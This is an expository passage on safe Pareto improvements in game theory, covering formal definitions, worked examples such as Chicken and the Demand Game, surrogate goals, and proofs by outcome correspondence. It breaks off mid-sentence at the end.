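# Safe Pareto improvements: formal definition and conditions for existence

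## Games, representatives and play that cannot be predicted

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game, or to how its players play it, that leaves every player at least as well off as ordinary play would have. Players can know this without working out what ordinary play would have been. In game theory, a "game" is any situation in which what each party gets depends on what the others do, such as a price war, a border dispute or a negotiation between two pieces of software. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. Parties who disagree about what they would have got without such a change will also disagree about whether it makes anyone worse off, which makes it hard to agree on one. Safe Pareto improvements are a way around that difficulty.

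Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) was the first published account and coined the term "surrogate goal". In its example, Alice fears that Bob will extort her by threatening her life. She makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and hopes that Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if Bob carries out that threat, she loses nothing she originally valued. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, formalised and generalised the idea under the name "safe Pareto improvements", and Oesterheld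 and Conitzer (2022) expanded the conference paper into a journal article with the same title.

### Outcomes, dominance, equilibrium and isomorphism

A normal-form game G consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function u. Each player picks one action without seeing what the others pick. Their picks together form an outcome a, and the number uᵢ(a) measures how much player i values it. A game for two players fits in a table, with Player 1 choosing the row and Player 2 the column. Each cell gives Player 1's utility first. Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Oesterheld and Conitzer use:

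| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good for every player, and a strict one if it is also better for at least one of them. For example, (Cooperate, Cooperate), which gives each player 3, is a strict Pareto improvement on (Defect, Defect), which gives each player 2. Under this definition, every outcome is a Pareto improvement on itself. This departs from common usage, but it is convenient when a change to a game helps in some cases and alters nothing in others.

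An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available outcome is a strict Pareto improvement on it. Three of the four cells above qualify. (Defect, Cooperate) is one of them because every other cell gives Player 1 a lower payoff. Its payoffs are 4 and 1, which shows that an outcome can be Pareto-optimal whether or not it is fair.

An action strictly dominates another if it pays its player more whatever the others do. Defect pays 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector, so it strictly dominates Cooperate. A player who wants only to raise her own utility has no reason to use a strictly dominated action, and one can strike it from the table. Doing so sometimes exposes further actions to the same treatment:

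| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

At first, neither of Player 1's actions dominates the other, since Up is better against Left and Down is better against Right. But Right is worse than Left for Player 2 in both rows, so it is removed. Up then gives Player 1 a payoff of 2 and Down gives 1, so Down is removed too, leaving only (Up, Left). The reduced game, Ḡ, is what remains of G after strictly dominated actions are removed until there are none left. It is unique because the order of removal does not affect the result, a standard theorem that Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) rely on in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*.

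A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, (Defect, Defect). An equilibrium is called pure if each player picks a single action, and mixed if players randomise.

The remaining notion is game isomorphism. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma, rename the actions "Keep silent" and "Confess", double Player 1's payoffs and add 4 to each, and leave Player 2's alone. The cell with 3, 3 becomes 10, 3, and the cell with 2, 2 becomes 8, 2. The new game is isomorphic to the old one. In general, two games are isomorphic if one can pair off each player's actions in the first with her actions in the second so that, for every outcome a and its counterpart a′,

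u′ᵢ(a′) = mᵢ · uᵢ(a) + bᵢ, with mᵢ > 0.

The scale factor mᵢ and the constant bᵢ may differ between players, but each player has one pair for the whole game. Rescaling utilities this way preserves each player's preferences over her options, including gambles, so both games have the same dominance relations and equilibria. Player 1 is the same person or company in both games, and if she measures both on one utility scale, she would much rather have the 10 than the 3. Two games can therefore pose the same strategic problem but differ in how well the players do.

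### Why nobody can say how Chicken will go

In the Prisoner's Dilemma most people accept that the players will defect if left to themselves. A binding agreement to cooperate then clearly benefits both. Chicken is different. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can Dare (drive on) or Swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs for what they call Symmetric Chicken:

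| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

No action strictly dominates another here. A driver does better by daring if the other swerves (5 rather than 3) and by swerving if the other dares (1 rather than −9). The game has two pure equilibria, (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare), and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Suppose your opponent dares with probability p. Daring then earns you −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p on average, and swerving earns you p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. These averages are equal when p = 1/6. If both players dare with probability 1/6, neither can gain by changing strategy. They crash one time in 36 and average 8/3 each.

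Suppose someone proposes a coin toss to decide who dares and who swerves, which gives each player 3 on average. Whether both should accept depends on what would have happened otherwise. Both gain a third of a point over the mixed equilibrium, but Player 1 drops from 5 to 3 if the alternative was (Dare, Swerve). If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, both will reject the coin toss. No other agreement would satisfy both of them either, because their expected payoffs total 10 and no outcome of the game yields more than 6 in total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that asking the players what they expect may not help, because a player who privately fears a crash can still improve her bargaining position by announcing that she intends to dare.

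Game theory has no accepted rule for predicting which equilibrium players will reach. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld call equilibrium selection an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem, and they doubt that one can safely assume equilibrium play. In Chicken, two drivers who each aim for their own favourite equilibrium will both dare, which is not an equilibrium. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out that when an outsider must decide whether two people should play Chicken or a different game, her choice may depend on which equilibrium of Chicken, if any, she expects them to reach.

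### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a Chicken-like game with two extra actions per player. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, have a desert between them in which neither took any interest until geologists found oil there. Both now want to annex it, and both worry about the war that would follow if neither gave way. Each country has four options. It can invade and claim the desert (DM, "Demand with Military"). It can yield the desert but build defences for its existing territory (RM, "Refrain with Military"). It can raise no army and send only its leader to press the claim (DL, "Demand with Leader"). Or it can neither claim nor arm (RL). Oesterheld and Conitzer's manuscript of December 2021 has the following payoffs, with Aliceland as Player 1:

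| | RM | DM | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The conference paper of 2021 puts war at −5 each instead of −3. At that figure DM merely ties with the unarmed actions against an invader, but RM still strictly dominates them, so the reduced game contains the same actions.)

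An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim. Both armed actions therefore strictly dominate both unarmed ones, and the reduced game Ḡ consists of the four cells at the top left. Ḡ has the structure of Chicken. In one equilibrium Aliceland takes the desert, in another Bobbesia does, and there is always a risk that both invade.

The bottom-right block, where neither country has an army, has the same payoffs as the top-left block except when both countries demand. Two armed demands lead to war and give each country −3, while two unarmed demands give each 1. Both countries would therefore prefer to settle the dispute without armies, but a mutual ban on armies would, by itself, change how they play. Without armies, DL strictly dominates RL, because it gives 1 instead of 0 against a demand and 2 instead of 1 against restraint. Both countries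 would demand, and each would get 1. A country that would have won the desert in the armed game, for a payoff of 2, is worse off under the ban, so a country that expects to win will refuse to sign.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal keeps the ban and adds a fiction. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, led by Alice in Aliceland and by Bob in Bobbesia. The two parliaments tell their commissions to choose only between DL and RL, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were as bad as war. The commissions then play this altered game:

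| | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|
| **RL** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

To the commissions, the altered game is the top-left block of the original game with the actions renamed, so they have the same incentives to demand and to avoid a clash. Each commission should therefore back down or stand firm as it would have in the original game. If Aliceland would have got the desert, it still gets it. The result differs only when both commissions demand. In the original game, this means war. In the altered game, the commissions still count it as a disaster, but the countries, whose real utilities have not changed, receive 1 each. The outcome (DL, DL) plays the same role as Baumann's platinum sphere.

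All of this depends on the assumption that the commissions play the two games alike, which needs a separate defence. Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on a matching instruction from the other. Otherwise, either country could send an army against a neighbour that had just committed to not having one.

The Demand Game has a single symmetric equilibrium, in which each side plays DM with probability 1/4 and RM with probability 3/4. If the parliaments were sure that their commissions would play it, they could expect war one time in 16 and an average payoff of 3/4 each. Both would do better by agreeing on (RM, RM), which gives each side 1, so one might object that the fiction is unnecessary. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity, and that although some games have a "focal" equilibrium, one so obvious that everyone expects it,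 many do not. The reply seems right, because if Aliceland's payoff for winning the desert were slightly higher than Bobbesia's, the argument from symmetry would no longer apply but the danger of war would remain.

### Trusting a representative without predicting her

In the Demand Game, the countries are the original players, whose welfare counts, and the commissions are their representatives, who choose the actions under instructions. A parliament could order its commission to play DM, but it trusts the commission's judgement above its own and would rather tell it to make whatever demands it thinks best for the country. The parliament can prefer this even if it has no idea which demands will result. Similarly, a client may trust a lawyer to decide whether to settle because the client cannot tell what the right decision is.

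Economists study delegation as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal hands a decision to a better-placed agent. The original players here delegate for the same reason. But the principal–agent literature is mostly about agents with preferences of their own, such as a manager who would like to work less than the shareholders want, and about how to restrain them by limiting their choices or designing their pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that representatives pursue whatever utilities their instructions specify. The original players still restrict choices and may still use pay (a parliament could reward its commission according to the altered table), but they do so to change which game two loyal representatives play against each other.

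The representatives could be people working under contract or, in a more futuristic case that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention, software whose goals are written into publicly verifiable contracts on a blockchain. Either way, the instructions are binding, and each side can see the other's. If a representative is told to play a game as well as she can, she plays it in the usual simultaneous way and cannot commit herself further or delegate again.

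If the original players change nothing, their representatives play G, and Π(G) denotes the outcome. The players judge any proposed change against this default. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld and Conitzer take Π(G) to be (Defect, Defect) with certainty. For the Demand Game, they treat it as a random variable whose probabilities the original players are unable or unwilling to estimate, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. Without those probabilities, the players cannot look for a change that beats the default on average, so they need one that leaves each of them at least as well off however Π(G) would have turned out.

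## What makes a Pareto improvement safe

The two parliaments in the Demand Game want a change that leaves neither country worse off, however their commissions would have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer define such a change in terms of subset games. A subset game of G uses some or all of G's actions and may give the representatives different utilities to pursue. A subset game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if

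u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty,

and the inequality has to hold for every player. The SPI is strict if there is also a positive probability that uᵢ(Π(G′)) > uᵢ(Π(G)) for some player i. (The web version of the paper prints Π(G′) on both sides of this last inequality, a condition that no game can meet.)

Both sides of the definition use u, the original players' utilities, so a clash of unarmed demands in the altered Demand Game counts as 1 for each country, even though the commissions act on a utility of −3. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simpler example. If both players tell their representatives that they can only play Cooperate, the outcome must be (Cooperate, Cooperate), which gives each player 3 instead of the default 2. The restricted game is therefore a strict SPI, but not an interesting one, because everyone already agrees on what the default outcome would be.

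### Certainty without probabilities

Π describes how the representatives play by assigning an outcome to every game that the original players might give them. The original players do not know Π, so Π(G) and Π(G′) are random variables to them. The representatives will play only one of the two games, and Π assigns to the other the outcome those same representatives would have reached in it.

The definition concerns the joint distribution of the two games' outcomes. Suppose that G ends half the time with payoffs of 5 and 1 and half the time with 1 and 5, and that G′ has the same odds. If the results of the two games are independent, then in a quarter of cases Player 1 would have got 5 in G but gets 1 in G′, so G′ is not an SPI even though her average payoff is the same in both games. To show that a change is safe, one has to know how the outcomes of the two games are related, which Oesterheld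 and Conitzer express as an "outcome correspondence".

Oesterheld and Conitzer require that no player regret changing the game from G to G′, even in the worst case, because the players have no probabilities for Π(G). If they did, they could order their representatives to follow a lottery over outcomes that gives everyone more on average. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* connects this requirement to the dominance principle of decision theory, with each possible way of playing all the games as a state of the world. If G′ is at least as good for a player as G in every state, the player can choose G′ without assigning probabilities to the states.

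A player who delegates still needs some beliefs about Π, the way the representatives play, because if any Π were possible, they might play G well and G′ badly. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only qualitative beliefs: that representatives avoid strictly dominated actions and play isomorphic games alike. "With certainty" means with certainty given those assumptions.

### How strict is strict?

Every game is a weak SPI on itself, so the interesting claims are about strict SPIs. But proving that an SPI is strict requires knowing which outcomes have positive probability, and the players may not know this. For example, the altered Demand Game is a strict SPI only if there is some chance that both commissions would have invaded. If one of them would always have backed down, the change leaves both players no better or worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer mostly leave strictness aside for this reason.

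Later papers define strictness without probabilities, but in different ways. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld count an improvement as strict if at least one outcome of the reduced game, however unlikely, has a counterpart that is better for someone. *Choosing What Game to Play* requires a strict improvement in every state. The altered Demand Game does not meet this requirement, because a country that would have won the desert in the original game also wins it in the new one, with the same payoffs for both sides. The paper also mentions a looser alternative that requires a strict improvement in at least one possible state.

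### Why ordinary agreements fail

In Symmetric Chicken, a player who is sure of getting 5 will reject a coin toss worth 3, but much less confidence is enough to block an agreement. Suppose Player 1 believes that the game will end in (Dare, Swerve) or (Swerve, Dare), and assigns probability q to the first, in which she dares. She then expects 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is more than 3 when q exceeds one half. If each player thinks she has a 60% chance of being the one who dares, each expects 3.4. Together they expect 6.8, more than the 6 points available, so no agreement can satisfy both.

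Sauerberg and Oesterheld point to "folk theorems", which show that players with commitment devices can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what she can guarantee herself. In Chicken, a player can guarantee herself 1 by swerving, so the players can agree on any weighting of the coin. But the theorems don't give two people who disagree about the default a reason to settle on the same weighting.

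A simple scheme shows how much a player can gain by overstating what she expects. Suppose a mediator promises each player whatever she says she expects from the game, plus half of what is then left of the 6 points. If the players report c₁ and c₂, Player 1 receives

c₁ + (6 − c₁ − c₂)/2 = 3 + (c₁ − c₂)/2.

Each point a player adds to her report earns her half a point, as long as a deal still results. Two players who privately expect the mixed equilibrium, worth 8/3 to each, would get 3 each by reporting honestly. If both report 3.5 instead, their claims total 7, the mediator has only 6 to divide, and the deal both wanted falls through. An SPI avoids this because its terms do not depend on anyone's estimate of the default.

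### Better on average, across the board, or case by case

"This change makes us better off" can mean that each player's average payoff rises, that every possible new outcome is at least as good as every possible old one, or that each old outcome has a new counterpart that is at least as good. A variant of Chicken from Sauerberg and Oesterheld distinguishes these three meanings. Player 2 gets a third action, Concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0 whatever Player 1 does. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so the reduced game excludes Concede and default play is the same as in Symmetric Chicken. But if the players can make binding agreements and transfer points to each other, they now have 8 points to share.

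The players could agree that Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays her 4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead use the extra points to construct a new game in which every payoff v from Chicken becomes 0.5v + 2.5. The table compares the two proposals with each possible default. The last column assumes that the players act in the new game as they would have in the old one.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Equal split | New game |
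|---|---|---|---|
| **(Dare, Dare)** | −9, −9 | 4, 4 | −2, −2 |
| **(Dare, Swerve)** | 5, 1 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |
| **(Swerve, Dare)** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **(Swerve, Swerve)** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

The equal split has a higher expected payoff under many beliefs. Someone sure of the mixed equilibrium expects 8/3 from the default, 23/6 (about 3.8) from the new game and 4 from the split, so she would choose the split. The split is still unsafe, because a player who would have dared successfully gets 4 instead of 5. Two players who both expect 5 will refuse the equal split and any other division of the 8 points.

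The same two players have no reason to refuse the new game. Each still expects 5 from it, and if both are wrong, they lose 2 points each instead of 9. The new game is an isomorphism SPI, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld define as one where the reduced forms of G and G′ are isomorphic and each outcome's counterpart is at least as good for every player, and strictly better for at least one player in at least one outcome. Two games can have more than one isomorphism between them, but all of them have the same effect on utilities, so it does not matter which one is used. The drawback of this safety is that the players can still crash in the new game, and a pair who knew they were going to crash would much prefer the split.

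A simple SPI makes every outcome of the reduced G′ at least as good for every player as every outcome of Ḡ, again with a strict gain somewhere. It rests on a weaker assumption than an isomorphism SPI, because the players need to believe only that play would have stayed within Ḡ, not that anyone plays two games the same way. But its condition on the payoffs is harder to meet. In the Chicken variant, each player would have to be guaranteed at least 5, for a total of 10, but only 8 points are available. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple SPI exists because (Defect, Defect) is the only outcome of Ḡ.

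If a change is safe in either of these ways, each player's average payoff is at least as high as before under any beliefs that fit the assumptions, even if the players' beliefs differ. A change that raises the average under one set of beliefs may lower it under another, as the equal split shows.

### Definitions for other kinds of change

Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition covers only subset games, though they note that other instructions can also guarantee improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) removes this restriction. In its model, players have probabilistic beliefs and submit computer programs that can read one another before acting. An SPI is a function f that turns any pair of programs p into a new pair f(p). Every player must do at least as well under f(p) as under p for every p, and some player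 must do better under f(p) than under p for at least one p.

This allows improvements that a subset game cannot produce. In their Scheduling Game, two people have software assistants choose one of three meeting slots. Slot 1 gives payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, slot 3 gives 1 and 1, and both people get 0 if the assistants pick different slots. Suppose f alters the programs so that they go to slot 3 whenever the original programs would have picked different slots, a form of "renegotiation". Meetings that would have happened anyway are unchanged, and both people get 1 instead of 0 whenever the original programs would have failed to agree. Giving the assistants new utilities cannot achieve this. Each slot is the best reply to itself, so no action is strictly dominated, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe that changing the representatives' utilities in such a game yields only simple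 SPIs. A simple SPI would have to give both people 3, which no slot does.

The definition is narrower in another respect, because f has to improve on every pair of programs, including foolish ones. The instruction to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this requirement. One possible pair of programs leads to (Defect, Cooperate), which gives Player 1 a payoff of 4, and mutual cooperation would cut this to 3. The instruction is an SPI for Oesterheld and Conitzer only because they assume that no representative cooperates by default.

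The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* informally describes SPIs as changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off regardless of their original strategies. The formal definition in Appendix B.1 requires f to leave everyone at least as well off for all p in some space P, chosen by whoever states the SPI. If P contains every program, the result is close to DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition. The result is Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition if each p consists of the true game G and a way of playing Π that satisfies their assumptions, and f replaces G with G′. "With certainty" then means "for every permitted Π". According to the agenda, Oesterheld said he means the definition to allow other choices of P too. The phrase "regardless of their original strategies" therefore overstates what some SPIs guarantee, since the guarantee covers only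 the cases in P.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's definitions of simple and isomorphism SPIs start from what earlier papers had to prove. Those papers defined safety, stated assumptions about play separately, and then proved that certain games were safe. Under the new definitions, G′ can be any game, including one with payments or outside participants, and the rule for discarding irrational actions can be replaced with another. Read literally, though, the isomorphism definition does not cover the Demand Game. It gives each player one utility function for both games, whereas the altered Demand Game works because the commissions and the countries value a clash differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld evidently do not mean to exclude such cases, since they include them in their experiments.

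The broadest notion is the "safe improvement" in *Choosing What Game to Play*, where a principal picks a game for other people to play. She ranks the outcomes, possibly incompletely, and G′ is a safe improvement on G if she ranks the outcome of G′ at least as high as that of G in every state her assumptions allow. If she uses the original players' Pareto ordering, this is Oesterheld and Conitzer's notion. Her ordering can instead favour one player or her own profit. For example, raising all of Player 1's payoffs in Chicken by 1 and lowering all of Player 2's by 1 gives a game isomorphic to the original. For Player 1's friends, the new game is a safe improvement, but it is not a Pareto improvement.

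The principal can also choose her own assumptions about play, which allows SPIs that are neither simple nor isomorphic. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each play High or Low. The original game gives each agent 8 for mutual High and 7 for mutual Low. The new game gives them 9 and 8 for mutual High, still gives each 7 for mutual Low, and slightly changes the other payoffs so that High is more attractive to both. Suppose that the agents always reach a pure equilibrium, which here means both High or both Low, and that neither switches from High to Low when High becomes more attractive. Mutual High then improves from 8, 8 to 9, 8, and mutual Low either stays at 7, 7 or changes to mutual High at 9, 8. The new game is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, even though no rescaling turns one payoff table into the other. This conclusion is only as convincing as its assumptions, and the paper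 calls the assumption of equilibrium play questionable when a game has several equilibria.

### Better than which default?

The definition compares Π(G), where nobody changes anything, with Π(G′), where everybody does. It leaves out the players' other options, so an SPI on the default need not be better than some other instruction they might have agreed on. Suppose Aliceland would have lost the desert in the Demand Game. It gets 0 both by default and under the SPI, but a plain ban on armies would have given it 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk, following Oesterheld, calls this the "justification gap".

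The definition also doesn't cover whether a player would adopt an SPI unilaterally. DiGiovanni and colleagues stress that an SPI leaves everyone at least as well off after the event, but that showing each player would choose it beforehand requires a separate argument. A player may worry that appearing willing to accept a Pareto improvement will weaken her bargaining position. In a 2026 post, the Center on Long-Term Risk also lists signalling aggressiveness as an obstacle to individual players choosing to take part.

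A deeper difficulty is that the same Π appears on both sides of the inequality. Suppose that, if nobody had thought of SPIs, Aliceland would have appointed a bold commission and Bobbesia a cautious one. Aliceland would have taken the desert, with a payoff of 2 for Aliceland and 0 for Bobbesia. Now suppose Bobbesia's parliament expects both countries to sign the agreement to settle the matter without armies. A clash would then be harmless, so it appoints a bold commission too. Both commissions demand the desert, and each country gets 1. The agreement is still an SPI by the definition, because these two commissions would otherwise have gone to war, with a payoff of −3 each. But Aliceland gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had if the agreement had never been on offer.

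The commissions are not at fault here. Their instructions tell them to count a clash as −3, so they have no new reason to be reckless. The parliaments do, since they know what a clash will really cost. In the terms of the research agenda, this is a moral hazard: agents may choose higher demands as inputs to an SPI because they expect it to soften the conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that counterparts will foresee this and take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. It offers two working definitions of that condition:

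- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part.

Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded 50% had it known that the other side would stay out. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. The same is true of Bobbesia if it appoints its bold commission before Aliceland signs and keeps it either way. Aliceland then faces that commission whatever it does, so it gains by signing, getting 1 instead of −3. Participation independence is enough to make Aliceland sign, but it does not guarantee that Aliceland is better off than if the agreement had never been possible.

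The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the case for participation independence straightforward, because a party that takes part bargains from a position no worse than if it had refused. It is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, but sees one clear advantage. If the other side refuses to take part, an agent that has kept its demands where they would have been without the expected deal has not made conflict more likely. Choosing a bold Bobbesian commission in the expectation of a deal would be dangerous if the deal collapsed.

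It may help for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal before it settles its demands, because whoever sets the demands then has a stake in the threats that follow. In the Demand Game, this would mean that every later choice about how hard to bargain is made by the commissions, which dread a clash, rather than by the indifferent parliaments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider players who can credibly reveal their default way of playing and commit to act on it. This removes any dispute about what the default is, although a player who expects the commitment could still adopt a more aggressive default before revealing it.

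One scheme in *Expanding and Evaluating* needs several assumptions to keep the default fixed. The players sell an outsider a security that pays out when their game goes badly, and they share the proceeds. The security is worth more when the game looks worse, so the players would profit from committing to riskier play before the sale. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players make no other commitments until they have sold it. They also assume that the buyer does not influence play and that the price does not change the players' beliefs about each other. An escrow account can keep the price hidden until the game is over.

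## Proving an improvement by matching outcomes between games

The parliaments in the Demand Game can't predict how their commissions would play, but they can hold a belief that links the two versions of the game, such as "if both commissions would have invaded, both will demand the desert under the ban". Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a belief an outcome correspondence, and they combine these beliefs to prove that games are SPIs.

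Let Φ be a map that assigns to each outcome a of G a set Φ(a) of outcomes of G′. Then G corresponds to G′ under Φ, written G ∼Φ G′, if

Π(G′) ∈ Φ(Π(G)) with certainty.

If Φ(a) contains a single outcome, anyone who knew that G would end in a could predict exactly how G′ would end. If Φ(a) contains more than one outcome, say a′ and a″, they could predict only that G′ would end in one of them.

A correspondence is a claim about Π, the people or programs that play the games, so the payoff tables alone can't make it true. Suppose that two versions of Chicken have the same payoffs but different names for the actions. If the drivers ignore the names, they will play both versions alike, and the map that pairs each outcome with its renamed counterpart is a true correspondence. But if they take the names as a hint, they may swerve in one version and crash in the other, which would make the same correspondence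 false.

### Rules of inference

Some correspondences follow from others, whoever the players are. Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper lists these rules, with H standing for any third game:

| Rule | Given | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Nothing | G ∼ G under the map that sends each a to {a} |
| **Inverse** | G ∼Φ G′ | G′ ∼ G under Φ⁻¹, where Φ⁻¹(a′) contains every a such that a′ ∈ Φ(a) |
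| **Composition** | G ∼Φ G′ and G′ ∼Ψ H | G ∼ H under Ψ∘Φ, which applies Φ and then applies Ψ to every outcome in the result |
| **Weakening** | G ∼Φ G′, and Ξ(a) contains Φ(a) for every a | G ∼Ξ G′ |
| **Trivial correspondence** | Nothing | G ∼ G′ under the map that sends every a to the set of all outcomes of G′ |
| **Never played** | G ∼Φ G′ and Φ(a) is empty | Π(G) is not a, with certainty |

The rules follow directly from the definition. For composition, Π(G′) lies in Φ(Π(G)) and Π(H) lies in Ψ(Π(G′)), so Π(H) is among the outcomes reachable from Π(G) by applying Φ and then Ψ. The trivial correspondence holds because G′ must have some outcome. The last rule holds for the same reason, since if Φ(a) is empty and G ended in a, Π(G′) would have to be a member of the empty set. Combined with the inverse rule, it also excludes any outcome of G′ that appears in none of the sets Φ(a).

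An empty set in a correspondence therefore expresses the belief that players will never do a certain thing, such as take an action that a rational player avoids.

The rules for identity, inverse and composition resemble the properties of an equivalence relation, but ∼ is not one, because each statement also depends on a map. We can still use ∼ to define ordinary relations, such as one that ranks G′ above G if some correspondence from G to G′ never lowers anyone's utility. By composition, a game that ranks above G′ also ranks above G. Players who have found one safe improvement can therefore look for a way to improve on that game without going back to the original.

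### An example with three outcomes

Suppose two cities want to host the same trade fair. Their mayors can negotiate directly (G) or under the rules of a trade federation (G′). In direct talks, City 1 hosts (a), City 2 hosts (b) or the talks collapse (c). Under the federation's rules, City 1 hosts (d), City 2 hosts (e) or the fair goes to a small town near City 2 (f).

To compare the two, the cities imagine a third game, H, which nobody intends to play. It is a pure test of nerves that ends when Mayor 2 gives way (x) or Mayor 1 gives way (y). The cities know their mayors well enough to accept two correspondences:

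- G ∼Φ H, with Φ(a) = {x}, Φ(b) = {y} and Φ(c) = {y}.
- G′ ∼Ψ H, with Ψ(d) = {x}, Ψ(e) = {y} and Ψ(f) = ∅.

Both correspondences lead to H, so the cities have to reverse Ψ to get from G to G′. The inverse gives Ψ⁻¹(x) = {d} and Ψ⁻¹(y) = {e}. Composing it with Φ gives the following matches:

| Outcome of G | Payoffs | Outcome of H | Outcome of G′ | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4, 1 | x | d | 5, 1 |
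| **b** | 1, 4 | y | e | 2, 4 |
| **c** | 0, 0 | y | e | 2, 4 |

Neither city is worse off in any row, so the federation's rules are safe for both. Outcome f, with payoffs of 0 and 3, would be worse for both cities than b, but it never occurs because Ψ(f) is empty.

Inverting Φ may give more than one outcome. Φ⁻¹(y) is {b, c}, so someone who learned that the fair went to City 2 under the federation's rules still wouldn't know whether direct talks would have collapsed.

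Now suppose the cities are less sure what their mayors will do and think that f might also happen when Mayor 1 is the one to give way. Then Ψ(f) = {y} and Ψ⁻¹(y) = {e, f}, so b leads to "e or f", and the proof fails because f is worse than b. The federation's rules may still be safe, but the cities' beliefs are no longer enough to prove it.

*Choosing What Game to Play* adds a rule missing from the earlier list. If two correspondences both hold between the same two games, then Π(G′) lies in the intersection of the sets they assign to Π(G). Suppose the cities also believe that the federation would move the fair to the small town only if direct talks would have collapsed. This belief maps a and b to {d, e} and c to {d, e, f}. Intersecting these sets with the earlier ones leaves {d} for a, {e} for b and {e, f} for c. Since f is worth 0 and 3, and a collapse is worth nothing to either city, the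 federation's rules are safe again.

### A safe improvement exists exactly when outcomes match upwards

A correspondence Φ from G to G′ is Pareto-improving if u(a′) ≥ u(a) for every outcome a of G and every a′ in Φ(a). As before, u stands for the original players' utilities. An outcome with an empty Φ(a) passes automatically. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 3 is the basis for every SPI they derive:

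**G′ is an SPI on G if and only if there is a Pareto-improving outcome correspondence from G to G′.**

For the "if" half, suppose that Φ is such a correspondence. Whatever Π(G) is, Π(G′) is in Φ(Π(G)), and every member of that set is at least as good for every player as Π(G). So u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty, which is the definition of an SPI.

For the "only if" half, suppose that G′ is an SPI on G, and let

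Φ(a) = {a′ : u(a′) ≥ u(a)},

so that Φ(a) contains every outcome of G′ that is at least as good as a for everyone. This map is Pareto-improving by construction. Because G′ is an SPI, Π(G′) is at least as good as Π(G) for every player, so it belongs to Φ(Π(G)), and G ∼Φ G′ holds. (The web version of the paper prints the premise of this half with the inequality the wrong way round.)

The second half is nearly a tautology, since its Φ only restates that G′ is safe, but it identifies the one correspondence to test. This Φ contains every other Pareto-improving correspondence, so if any of them holds, this Φ also holds by weakening.

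For example, the coin toss in Symmetric Chicken can be treated as a game with a single outcome worth 3 to each driver. That outcome is at least as good for both drivers as (Dare, Dare) and (Swerve, Swerve), so Φ maps both of these to it. One driver would prefer (Dare, Swerve) to it and the other would prefer (Swerve, Dare), so Φ maps those two to the empty set. The coin toss is therefore safe if and only if the drivers are certain that the game would not end in either of its pure equilibria, and few people would be certain of that.

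The Demand Game needs two correspondences. One connects the full game to its reduced form, in which only the armed actions remain, and the other connects the reduced form to the altered game that the commissions play under the ban. Composing them gives:

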